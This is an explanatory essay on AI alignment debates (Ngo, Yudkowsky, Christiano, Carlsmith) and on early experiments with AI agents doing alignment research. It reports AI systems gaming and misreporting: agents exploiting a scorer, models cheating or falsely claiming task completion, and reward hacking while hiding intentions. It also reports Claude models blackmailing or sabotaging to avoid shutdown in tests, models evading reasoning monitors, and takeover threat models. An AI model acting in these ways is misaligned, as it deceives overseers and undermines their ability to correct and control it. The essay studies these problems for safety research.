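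METR avoids part of this problem by measuring tasks in human working time. It records how long skilled people need for each task, then estimates the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. When METR compared several fields in 2025, this length was about an hour or more for the best models in software, competition mathematics and science questions. For operating a computer through its screen, it was roughly 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

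When two fields improve at a similar rate, a large gap in task length may mean only a short delay. If task lengths double every five months, a field that is 64 times behind is six doublings behind, so it would reach any given length two and a half years after the leading field.

Similar growth rates across fields are consistent with the deep world, where one improving ability raises every skill, and with the contingent world, as long as developers invest in every field. METR's comparison did not include leadership, negotiation or politics, so its results can't show how far AI systems lag in those skills.

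### The 2021 predictions after the Riemann proof

In 2021, Ngo observed that AI had mastered chess, Go and protein folding while remaining far less general than people had expected. He predicted that this pattern would continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

Ngo was right about theorems. The evidence from programming and physics also supports him, though people still have to choose the problems. His prediction that these systems would remain far from general looks weaker. His main example was a chess program that was useless for almost anything else, but GPT-6 Astra does research calculations, breaks into networks and runs personal agents that book people's travel. Ngo could reply that it is still far from matching people at everything, and he never said how general a system would have to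 be to prove him wrong.

Yudkowsky had accepted that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before a catastrophe, but he treated nanomachinery differently because, unlike a proof, it offers a way to change the world decisively. So far, AI's mathematical results fit his view of proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results OpenAI released in October, though he expected some uses to follow once people understood the ideas.

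After Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which is well below weapons grade but would alarm any government. This is compatible with his 2021 comment, since a harmless proof can still show that the AI that produced it is becoming dangerous. But his reaction is stronger than that comment might have led people to expect.

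Both men expected AI to be able to prove such a theorem before it could take over, so the proof doesn't favour either view. They disagree about what else a system capable of such a proof will be able to do. Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence needed may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that AI may solve the hardest problems in those fields while struggling to plan a wedding.

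An experiment could test this much more directly. Developers could take two copies of a model, give one extensive extra training in mathematics and physics but none in business, negotiation or politics, and then put both in charge of similar companies or political campaigns against human opponents. If the extra training helped a lot, that would support Yudkowsky's belief in a general core of ability. Ngo's view would gain support if the training made the model a much better scientist but hardly improved its strategy. A model that designed working nanomachinery with little training in the subject would also be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

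Outsiders can't easily run the experiment on the leading models. As Epoch AI notes, they don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are new to the models. Developers are also paying for specialised training environments in many industries. This suggests they don't expect general ability to be enough on its own, although training for one industry might still help in others.

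### Why AI lags on long tasks

AI is further behind at running a business than at proving theorems. This could be because skill in science transfers weakly to strategy, but success so far seems to depend more on how quickly a task gives feedback than on its subject. Cicero did well at Diplomacy, a game of alliances and betrayal, because it could play repeatedly. Agents that can do almost any physics calculation seem to be poor at choosing which physics problems to work on, a skill that takes much longer to judge. Both results would be surprising if science were simply easier for AI than gaining power.

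This also fits Ngo's view that slow feedback would hold back training for strategy. He distinguished training on bounded tasks from "open-ended" training, in which an AI earns rewards for achieving long-term goals in a rich environment. He assigned most of his probability of catastrophe to AI trained mainly in the open-ended way, which he thought was a long way off.

Slow feedback also makes AI's skill at long tasks hard to measure. By the usual statistical standards, it takes nearly 400 trials of each of two strategies to have a good chance of showing that one succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. An AI can attempt 400 mathematics problems in an afternoon, but comparing two business strategies this way would mean starting nearly 800 companies and waiting ten years, which is impractical. This shortage of trials keeps an AI from learning which strategy is better, and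 it also keeps researchers from finding out whether the AI has learned.

Some of the apparent lag may therefore come from poor tests. No human manager ran an identical shop for comparison with Anthropic's, so the shop's losses show that Claude made mistakes but not how far it was behind a person. The gap between code written and software released suggests that the lag is partly real, because that gap appears in ordinary use rather than on a benchmark. Even in ordinary use, though, the people around the AI may be holding it back.

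If scarce feedback is the main cause, the lag could shrink quickly once AI does this work in the real world. Millions of people now have agents that shop, write emails and arrange meetings, and each refused offer or cancelled order could become training data. That data would teach agents to handle the small decisions that make up much of business, long before anyone knew how a ten-year strategy had turned out.

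## Can people check alignment research done by a smarter AI?

A developer that accepts a wrong alignment result may not discover the error until it has built a dangerous system that relies on that result. Alignment research by AI therefore extends the safety range only if people can tell which results are right.

Even reviewers who rarely make mistakes can accept a lot of bad research. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 safety methods and 100 of them work. The reviewers accept all 100, plus 45 (5 per cent) of the 900 that don't work. Nearly a third of the methods they accept are then useless. If the bad methods are convincing enough to fool the reviewers 20 per cent of the time, the share rises to almost two thirds. A mathematician with a reliable proof-checking program avoids this problem, because the program rejects every invalid proof.

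Checking also affects what an AI learns, because developers can train it on reviewers' judgements. Flaws in those judgements can then become flaws in the AI. Carlsmith describes several ways this can happen even if the AI has no hidden agenda. It may appeal to the reviewers' biases, find ways to score well without doing the work well, or produce work they don't know how to judge.

### Is checking easier than producing?

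In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He appealed to practical experience in research and development but gave no particular example. Carlsmith mentions a very clean one, which is finding the prime factors of a number. Finding that 8,051 is 83 times 97 takes some work, but anyone can confirm it by multiplying, and no amount of intelligence can make a wrong pair pass. Engineering is often similar, though the checks are less perfect. Someone who could never design a better battery can still charge it and measure how long it lasts.

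Yudkowsky took the opposite view in the 2022 essay that Christiano was answering. He argued that if people can foresee everything an AI's plan will do, the AI must be weaker than they are in that field. He therefore denied that any AI output could be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check first. He also argued that people in the thirteenth century could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they didn't know. He used this example to explain how a superintelligence might influence human minds, but the point applies to any design.

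The thirteenth-century engineers could, however, build the machine and feel the cold air. They would have much more trouble discovering its other effects. Chemists developed CFC coolants in the late 1920s, but researchers didn't warn that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. Checking an AI's alignment is more like looking for damage to the ozone layer than feeling for cold air, because people need to know what the system will do in situations they haven't tried.

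How much a test proves also depends on who made the thing being tested. In Carlsmith's example, the usual tests of a solar cell are convincing partly because an ordinary company built it. A superintelligence might be able to build one that passes the same tests but doesn't work as intended. In practice, people judge both the work and the process that produced it. They usually know that a colleague is trying to do good research, but they have less evidence that an AI is.

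Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether an AI that is superhuman at research could persuade its reviewers to accept bad work. Yudkowsky expects an AI capable of world-changing research to be very good at manipulating people too. Christiano replied that developers would train it mainly for research and give it research tools, so it could well become superhuman at research before it does at manipulation. But reviewers can be misled even by an AI that is bad at persuasion, because training on human approval favours work that looks right, even if it is wrong.

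### What a proof-checking program leaves open

Formal proofs are the best case for Christiano's view. Hardly anyone could read the Riemann proof, but computer programs verified it. If alignment research consisted of such proofs, people could safely accept results from an AI far smarter than they are.

In his first conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous statement in number theory. In that case, he said, building an AI that only proves theorems would be a plausible way to save the world. But he considered alignment research very different. Ngo guessed that this was partly because humans have to understand and judge scientific work, while a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a factor.

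The analogy fails mainly because somebody has to decide what to prove. There is no accepted mathematical statement that means "this AI will never deceive its users". Researchers might define deception as giving an answer that contradicts the AI's best estimate, and an AI might then prove that a certain training method prevents it. A program could confirm the proof, but this would not reveal that the definition misses an AI that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements, or that a real neural network violates one of the proof's assumptions.

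### Experimental, formal and conceptual research

Carlsmith classifies research by how people can judge it. Experimental research makes predictions that people can test, and formal research consists of mathematics and logic that they can check by agreed rules. He calls research conceptual if neither method is available when people need to judge it, so they can only think and argue about it. Einstein's theory of relativity counts as experimental because it made testable predictions, even though it required enormous conceptual creativity.

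Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith thinks people should be about as good at judging such work as they are at judging biology or physics. In one study he cites, researchers penalised a model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide the intentions but kept reward hacking. Other researchers could test this result by repeating the experiment with a different model or penalty. Alignment research also has some advantages over biology and physics, since researchers can examine every part of a neural network and run experiments at computer speed.

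Conceptual alignment research includes working out how a future AI might go wrong, choosing a strategy, and writing a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). It also includes trying to define ideas such as agency mathematically, because a proof can't establish that the definition is the right one. Carlsmith compares this work to philosophy and to forecasting the distant future, fields in which experts often disagree for a very long time.

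In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that people had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Christiano, even though both were honest humans. He asks how the same people could verify the work of an alien mind that might be lying. Christiano is more optimistic about experiments, but he agrees that some of the highest-level questions will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning.

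Nobody can safely test how an AI will behave when it has a real chance to take over. Carlsmith replies that evidence often supports predictions about untested situations. For example, before he hands his acquaintance Bob a butcher's knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him. This is true, but most of that confidence comes from long experience of people with knives, and we have no comparable experience of superintelligences with a chance to take over.

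### Can experiments make conceptual work trustworthy?

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental and formal research first, then using a huge amount of it to learn how people can get trustworthy conceptual work from AI. One approach, called scalable oversight, uses AI to help people judge the work. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right.

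Researchers can test methods for checking a smarter AI's work in fields where somebody already knows the answer. They could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then ask physicists from other specialities to reproduce those results with the AI's help. If the physicists usually succeed, the method lets them judge work they couldn't have judged alone. For philosophy, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in arguments, find readers who miss them and see whether the method helps those readers spot them. Carlsmith also suggests simulating a small civilisation, so that people could check an AI's forecasts of its future by running the simulation forward.

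Researchers could also study whether good behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. Suppose people can judge physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They could train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it at level 3. Tools that reveal what an AI is trying to do could add evidence.

These experiments should eliminate bad methods with little effort, because a method that misses planted mistakes will probably miss real ones too. A success is harder to interpret, because a method that catches 95 of 100 planted mistakes may catch far fewer of those nobody thought to plant, and problems at level 3 may be difficult in a new way. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could judge new work in string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AIs debate it. But he needs the methods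 to work only for AI at the level of top human experts, where the gap between the AI and the people checking it is much smaller.

The proposal also seems circular, because somebody has to decide whether the experiments justify trusting AI with conceptual work, and that decision is partly conceptual. Carlsmith accepts this but thinks people could manage the amount of conceptual work required. He points out that engineers can build an AI that does physics without doing much physics themselves. However, they can use experiments to check whether the AI is good at physics. His plan would greatly reduce how much people have to judge unaided, but the judgement that remains may be the most important one.

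Experiments with automated research haven't yet tested whether people can check alignment research done by a smarter AI. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI that worked on ten known failures, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. The paper acknowledges that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

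### How honest AI researchers could produce a wrong safety case

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at AISI (2026), examines what could go wrong with plans like Carlsmith's. The researchers imagine a developer that builds a series of increasingly capable AI systems. At each stage, people and copies of the current AI study the next one and produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new system, which then helps to assess its successor.

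Bowkis and colleagues worry about a developer that fails to align the next system but is confident that it has succeeded. They set aside the possibility that a scheming AI deliberately sabotages the work. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next system, because the developer would then know that it had failed.

This could happen because much of the work consists of what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, whereas deciding what an honesty test implies about a more capable AI is much harder to supervise. Researchers can't safely give that AI a chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of weaker models and measurements of a model's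 internal activity.

Human scientists make such errors too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Physicists could correct their mistake because they could keep testing. In alignment, researchers might discover a mistake only after the developer has deployed a dangerous AI.

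Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find than human ones, partly because training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice. For example, if an AI makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, they catch 50 of the 100. If training then eliminates the kinds of error they caught, 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain. At the same rates, reviewers would catch only about 9 of those 50. The AI now makes half as many errors, but a clean review is weaker evidence that its research is right.

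AI may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an AI testing a model names the test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Later systems might use concepts that people can't follow at all. They could also produce so much research that reviewers have to rush. And they might invent their own measures of alignment, so that a flaw in one measure would affect every study that used it.

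Current models sometimes cheat or misreport their work when they can't complete a task. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests from 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing such a task in 29 per cent of samples. Because these tasks couldn't be completed honestly, the figures don't measure how often the models get ordinary research wrong. Bowkis and colleagues also say that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

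### Ten papers with the same flaw

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound given its assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how AI models behave, for example that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If that theory is wrong, all ten may fail.

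An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose people think there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI is scheming before they read the papers. An honest AI would pass all ten tests, while a scheming one would have a 50 per cent chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, a scheming AI has about 1 chance in 1,000 of passing them all, so ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1 per cent.

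Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming AI would pass every test. Its chance of passing all ten is then slightly more than 10 per cent, and after ten passes the probability that the AI is scheming is about 9 per cent. Another 90 papers based on the same theory would hardly change this. A developer that mistook the first ten papers for independent evidence would underestimate the probability of scheming by a factor of about 90.

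AIs doing research may share more assumptions than human researchers do, because many of them are copies of the same model or learned from the same data and reviewers. Some connections between papers are easy to see, such as the use of the same tool, but others don't show up when papers are compared two at a time. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records each result and whether they match, any two of these three facts look unrelated, but together they determine the third. New abilities can also create connections suddenly. If an AI learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes doubtful at once.

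People could rely on a few key papers instead of thousands, but then they would have to trust whoever chose them. Using AI from several companies might help a little, although those systems learn from much of the same human writing. Human researchers have this problem too, since they share training, fashions and blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect AI to make the problem worse, but they haven't measured how much worse.

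### What the AISI researchers propose

Bowkis and colleagues consider the same two remedies as Carlsmith, training on easier tasks and scalable oversight, and find problems with both. If researchers can't judge performance on the hard task, they can't directly measure whether training on an easier one helped. Scalable oversight can break a judgement into smaller questions, but this helps only if those questions are easier, and experts may still disagree about some of them. Existing methods also lack a procedure for combining the answers when each is an uncertain estimate that depends on the others. Debate can trace an argument to a faulty step, but a safety assessment may have no single decisive step.

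They propose several experiments, mostly on tasks where somebody knows the right answer:

- Give AI the notes and code from a research project that finished after its training data ended, and compare how it continues with what the human researchers did.
- Ask AI to predict sets of related events, to see whether it can combine evidence that isn't independent.
- Have non-specialists judge difficult work with various kinds of help, and compare their verdicts with those of specialists.
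- Tell one team's AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own AI, tries to find them.

A more unusual idea is to have AI compress a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people would have far less to check. A separate AI would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The better its predictions, the more information the new studies have preserved. But if the original studies share a mistake, a perfect summary will reproduce it.

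These experiments could show that a plan is failing before anyone depends on it. Like Carlsmith's, they are limited because a task with a known answer may differ from one that nobody has solved. According to the paper, researchers have made minimal progress so far on training AI to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably.

### Why capabilities research recovers more easily

Capabilities researchers also have to deal with AI that cheats or flatters them. If this slows their work as much as it slows alignment research, it may not change which comes first. Carlsmith finds some comfort in this. He also expects companies to spend heavily on better ways to judge AI's work, because they want AI to design products and cure diseases. Alignment researchers could use the same methods.

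But capabilities researchers have much better measurements than alignment researchers do. They can train a model, test how well it predicts text or solves problems, and keep whatever raises the score. If an AI has persuaded them to adopt a useless technique, the next training run will probably score lower than they expected. They lose time and money and try something else. An alignment technique that only teaches a model to look honest may improve every available score, and the failure that reveals the mistake could be irreversible.

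Capabilities research also requires taste and judgement, and alignment research has some good measurements, so the two differ in degree. Christiano thinks people can still learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures. In his view, the main difficulty is that nothing forces a developer to solve alignment before it builds more capable AI. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

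### Could a less dangerous AI do the research?

Mistakes in checking would be less dangerous if the AI doing the research were too limited to take over. Hope for such an AI lies behind a question Yudkowsky asked in Ngo and Yudkowsky: which restricted set of questions could an AI answer to save the world without needing dangerously general abilities? Ngo suggested alignment research.

Ngo imagined an AI trained on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It would reason very well within an experiment but lose track of what it was doing over a week or a month, because its training had not rewarded long-term memory. It might also have little awareness of itself or its situation.

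Yudkowsky agreed that limiting an AI's attention span is a sensible precaution but thought it could fail. He mentioned a language model that had trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens and then worked on passages of about 4,000. The tenfold jump didn't surprise Ngo, though a hundredfold one would have surprised him a little.

Yudkowsky's larger objection was that an AI weak enough to be safe might be too weak to help. He said he could build "a very safe rock" if a rock could save the world. He accepted that an AI that only analyses data from a particle collider would be safer than one that plans its own experiments, but he couldn't see how the safer one would prevent a catastrophe. He also saw no safety in having people carry out an AI's plans, because a human typing an email doesn't make it safer if nobody understands the DNA sequence in it.

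Ngo and Yudkowsky later discussed whether an AI could do science without deep understanding. Yudkowsky couldn't entirely rule out a scientist that has 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but he thought it very unlikely. Ngo found Yudkowsky's view more persuasive after they discussed what inventing nanotechnology would involve, but he still expected people to find increasingly clever ways to get useful work from narrow systems.

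Today's leading systems are much more general than the one Ngo imagined, so a developer that wanted a harmless specialist would probably have to train one separately. Carlsmith notes that keeping an AI ignorant of human psychology, game theory and computer security would mean giving up the usual training on internet text. He expects the leading systems to know about these subjects anyway, and thinks using them for alignment research is worth the extra risk.

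Ngo's idea is still useful for dividing up the work. An AI that studies one part of a neural network for an afternoon doesn't need a long-term goal, internet access or much knowledge of its own situation, so developers can withhold them for that task, even if the model could use all three. Withholding them is harder when the task is to plan how humanity should build a safe superintelligence, because a good plan has to predict what rival companies, governments and other AI systems will do. Such planning requires the broadest abilities, and people have the fewest ways to check the result.

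## How much alignment research can AI already do?

AI can already do some alignment research with little help if people first define a score for measuring progress. A team of agents can test hundreds of possible fixes for a measurable fault in a small model and find one that beats what experienced researchers propose in a day. People still decide which faults to work on and whether a good score means that a system is safe.

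### From Leike's proposal to the Superalignment team

Jan Leike proposed the "alignment MVP" in 2022, while at OpenAI. He argued that people can solve only a tiny share of all possible problems, and that a permanent solution to alignment may not be among them. He therefore suggested the smaller goal of building an AI aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors.

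In mid-2023 OpenAI made this an official plan and put Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge of the Superalignment team. According to AXRP's *24 – Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), they gave themselves four years, which put the deadline in mid-2027. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023) reports that the team would get a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Leike told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the approach was "pretty likely going to work". One of his reasons was that he thought, as Christiano does, that judging alignment research is easier than producing it.

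The team lasted less than a year. In its first paper, in December 2023, it studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Leike left in May 2024 over concerns about the priority OpenAI gave to safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike*. Sutskever left the same month, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike now leads alignment research at Anthropic, where he and his colleagues have given AI agents the problem from that first paper.

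### Nine agents and an open problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of Claude agents that invent and test alignment methods on their own. The agents worked on a small-scale version of the problem people face in supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A weak model, the teacher, labels a set of examples with many mistakes, and a stronger model, the student, learns from those labels. Ideally, the student draws on what it already knows and ends up better than its teacher.

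The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score when it learns from correct labels. In a hypothetical example, if the teacher scores 60 per cent, the best possible score is 80 per cent and the student scores 65 per cent, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap between the teacher's score and the best possible score.

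The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Then nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on the problem in parallel and shared their findings in a forum. Within five days, or 800 agent-hours, they recovered 0.97 of the gap. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

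Some of the agents' ideas struck Wen and colleagues as alien. One method used the student's internal representations of the examples to check, among other things, whether similar examples had received the same label from the teacher. Training the student only on the half of the examples whose labels fitted best recovered 0.75 of the gap. The researchers could still understand the ideas, and say that this took far less time than inventing them would have. That supports Leike and Christiano, at least for methods that a program can score.

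The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because the two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods, while the agents worked for 800 hours and could invent new ones. Nobody has given a human team the same time and freedom. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), called the results "very early and tentative signs" that AI research can be automated.

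People chose the problem, built the tests and gave each agent a different, rather vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and achieved less. But agents given more detailed guidance, in the form of a fixed sequence of steps, did worse than agents that planned their own work.

### How the agents cheated

A program scored the agents' answers, and the agents could submit as many times as they liked. Some used the scores to find the correct labels for the questions they were least sure about. Each question had two possible answers, so an agent could change one answer, leave the rest alone and see whether the score rose. Other agents trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the result that happened to score highest.

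On two other tasks, judging solutions to maths and coding problems, the agents found ways to avoid the research problem. In maths, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. In coding, they ran the programs to see which worked. These methods score well but don't show how a weak teacher can supervise a strong student.

The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team blocked the old ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours. The 0.97 result comes from the chat task. The team used that task for the main experiment because it was harder to game, but unlimited submissions may still have inflated the result.

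The team then tested the methods on the maths and coding tasks. The best one worked on both, while another worked only on maths. The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It had earlier recovered 0.78 of the gap, but here the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they applied it badly, since they tried only one simple way of drawing out what the model already knew.

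In this study, AI replaced researchers in the middle of a project, thinking of methods, writing code and running experiments. People could not trust the results without checking them. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new data, and their own tests support this.

### Ten faults with known tests

A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, made cheating harder by having the agents submit a trained model instead of a list of answers and by hiding the test questions from them. The agents, now running Claude Opus 4.8, had to reduce faults such as deception, flattery and power-seeking in small open models. Each method got about half an hour of training on one graphics processor.

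Several benchmarks measured each fault. An agent's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on them, so it couldn't succeed by fixing a fault in only one kind of test. A method that closed 40 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on each of three benchmarks would score 40 per cent. One that closed 90 per cent of the gap on the first, 30 per cent on the second and none on the third would have the same ordinary average but score zero.

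The agents' top-scoring methods reduced all ten faults on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly persisted when another AI tried to provoke the faults in conversation.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for every fault, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. At the study's rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, not counting the graphics processors, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

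This comparison isn't quite fair either. The researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 methods. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores exaggerates how good that method is. For example, if 150 equally good methods have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will typically be about 5 points too high.

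A different comparison is better evidence that AI can replace researchers here. The team started 30 runs from human-written ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no difference. This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that starting directions helped, but the newer agents were more capable and began with a literature survey compiled by other agents.

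The agents did tend to choose similar methods. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and on power-seeking, 95 per cent trained it to prefer better answers to worse ones. Both approaches dominate the published literature, so human researchers might have converged on them too. Still, Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of similarity.

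The most relevant experiment for Leike's plan used a slightly weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 examples, while published training pipelines for open models have used hundreds of thousands or more.

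This result is striking, but the early version had already learned from some alignment data, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the same score used to compare the two models. The ten faults are only a small part of what could go wrong. The study also did not test whether the improvements would survive the long training on other tasks that developers use to make models more capable.

### What human-led research had achieved by 2026

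Alignment research had made progress by the time AI agents began contributing to it. In November 2025, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", though he was still very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*).

One of the clearest successes was reducing the blackmail mentioned earlier. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to reach a goal or avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made such behavior less common. The researchers concluded that the company's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, which hadn't taught Claude how to behave when it could act on its own.

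Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it only reduced its rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent.

Another set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked just as well with one twenty-eighth of the data, even though it looked much less like the tests. Training on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, also helped. In one experiment it reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit survived later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

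Training directly on imitations of the test improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. This is a concern for automated alignment research, because an agent rewarded for a test score has a strong incentive to choose this kind of training.

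AI did a large part of this work under human direction. People decided what to investigate and designed the experiments, while Claude wrote the dilemmas, answered them and rewrote its answers to fit the constitution. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. So AI had clearly met the threshold of helping with alignment research, and this research changed how Anthropic trains its products.

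These methods did not solve the wider problem. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. Anthropic had used them for months when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the real internet during a cybersecurity exercise. In August, the company attributed that and similar incidents partly to poor security, but also to two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that safety screening of training data can also fail.

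In December Lindsey (2026), the head of Anthropic's interpretability work, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This suggests that successes like the one with ethical advice are hard to repeat.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. It could help people trust an AI that does research, because they could check what the AI was trying to do as well as what it wrote. For years Anthropic's team hoped to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how these work together. Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

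Translating a language model's internal activity into words has worked better. This activity consists of long lists of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one AI to describe such a list in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Both earn rewards for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about what the model was doing.

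Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers also tested AI agents that investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. People had chosen the model's flaw in advance, so they could tell whether an agent had found it.

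However, training rewards a description for helping to reconstruct the numbers and doesn't directly reward truth, so the researchers confirmed their main findings with other methods. Anthropic's live monitoring now builds on tools of this kind, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

People can often catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this method is getting weaker, so better tools are becoming urgent. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Increases in model capability can thus make existing alignment methods less effective.

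Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed direction in a similar way a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) says that attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks have been disappointing, and that most existing techniques struggle with large models, long reasoning and agents. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (2026), Barez, at Oxford, complains that explanations of a model rarely lead to a correction. He proposes a system that would let a user, such as a doctor, ask why a model gave some answer and then tell it what to change.

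Researchers had come to believe that neural networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons, partly because one neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that ordinary design problems in that model caused most of the confusion. After some standard improvements, at least 99 per cent of the neurons in the final layer of such a model are easy to interpret. If this working hypothesis also holds for the largest language models, AI agents could run huge numbers of experiments on individual neurons and people could check the results. Even then, knowing what each neuron responds to would not be enough to explain why a model lied.

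### Who decides what to measure?

In all the work with agents described here, people supplied the question and some way to recognise a good answer. Bowkis and colleagues consider this typical of an early stage of automation. At a later stage, they expect AI to invent new lines of research and ways to measure progress in them. Their example of a line of research is weak-to-strong supervision, and their example of a measure is the performance gap recovered. People gave Wen and colleagues' agents this same problem and score.

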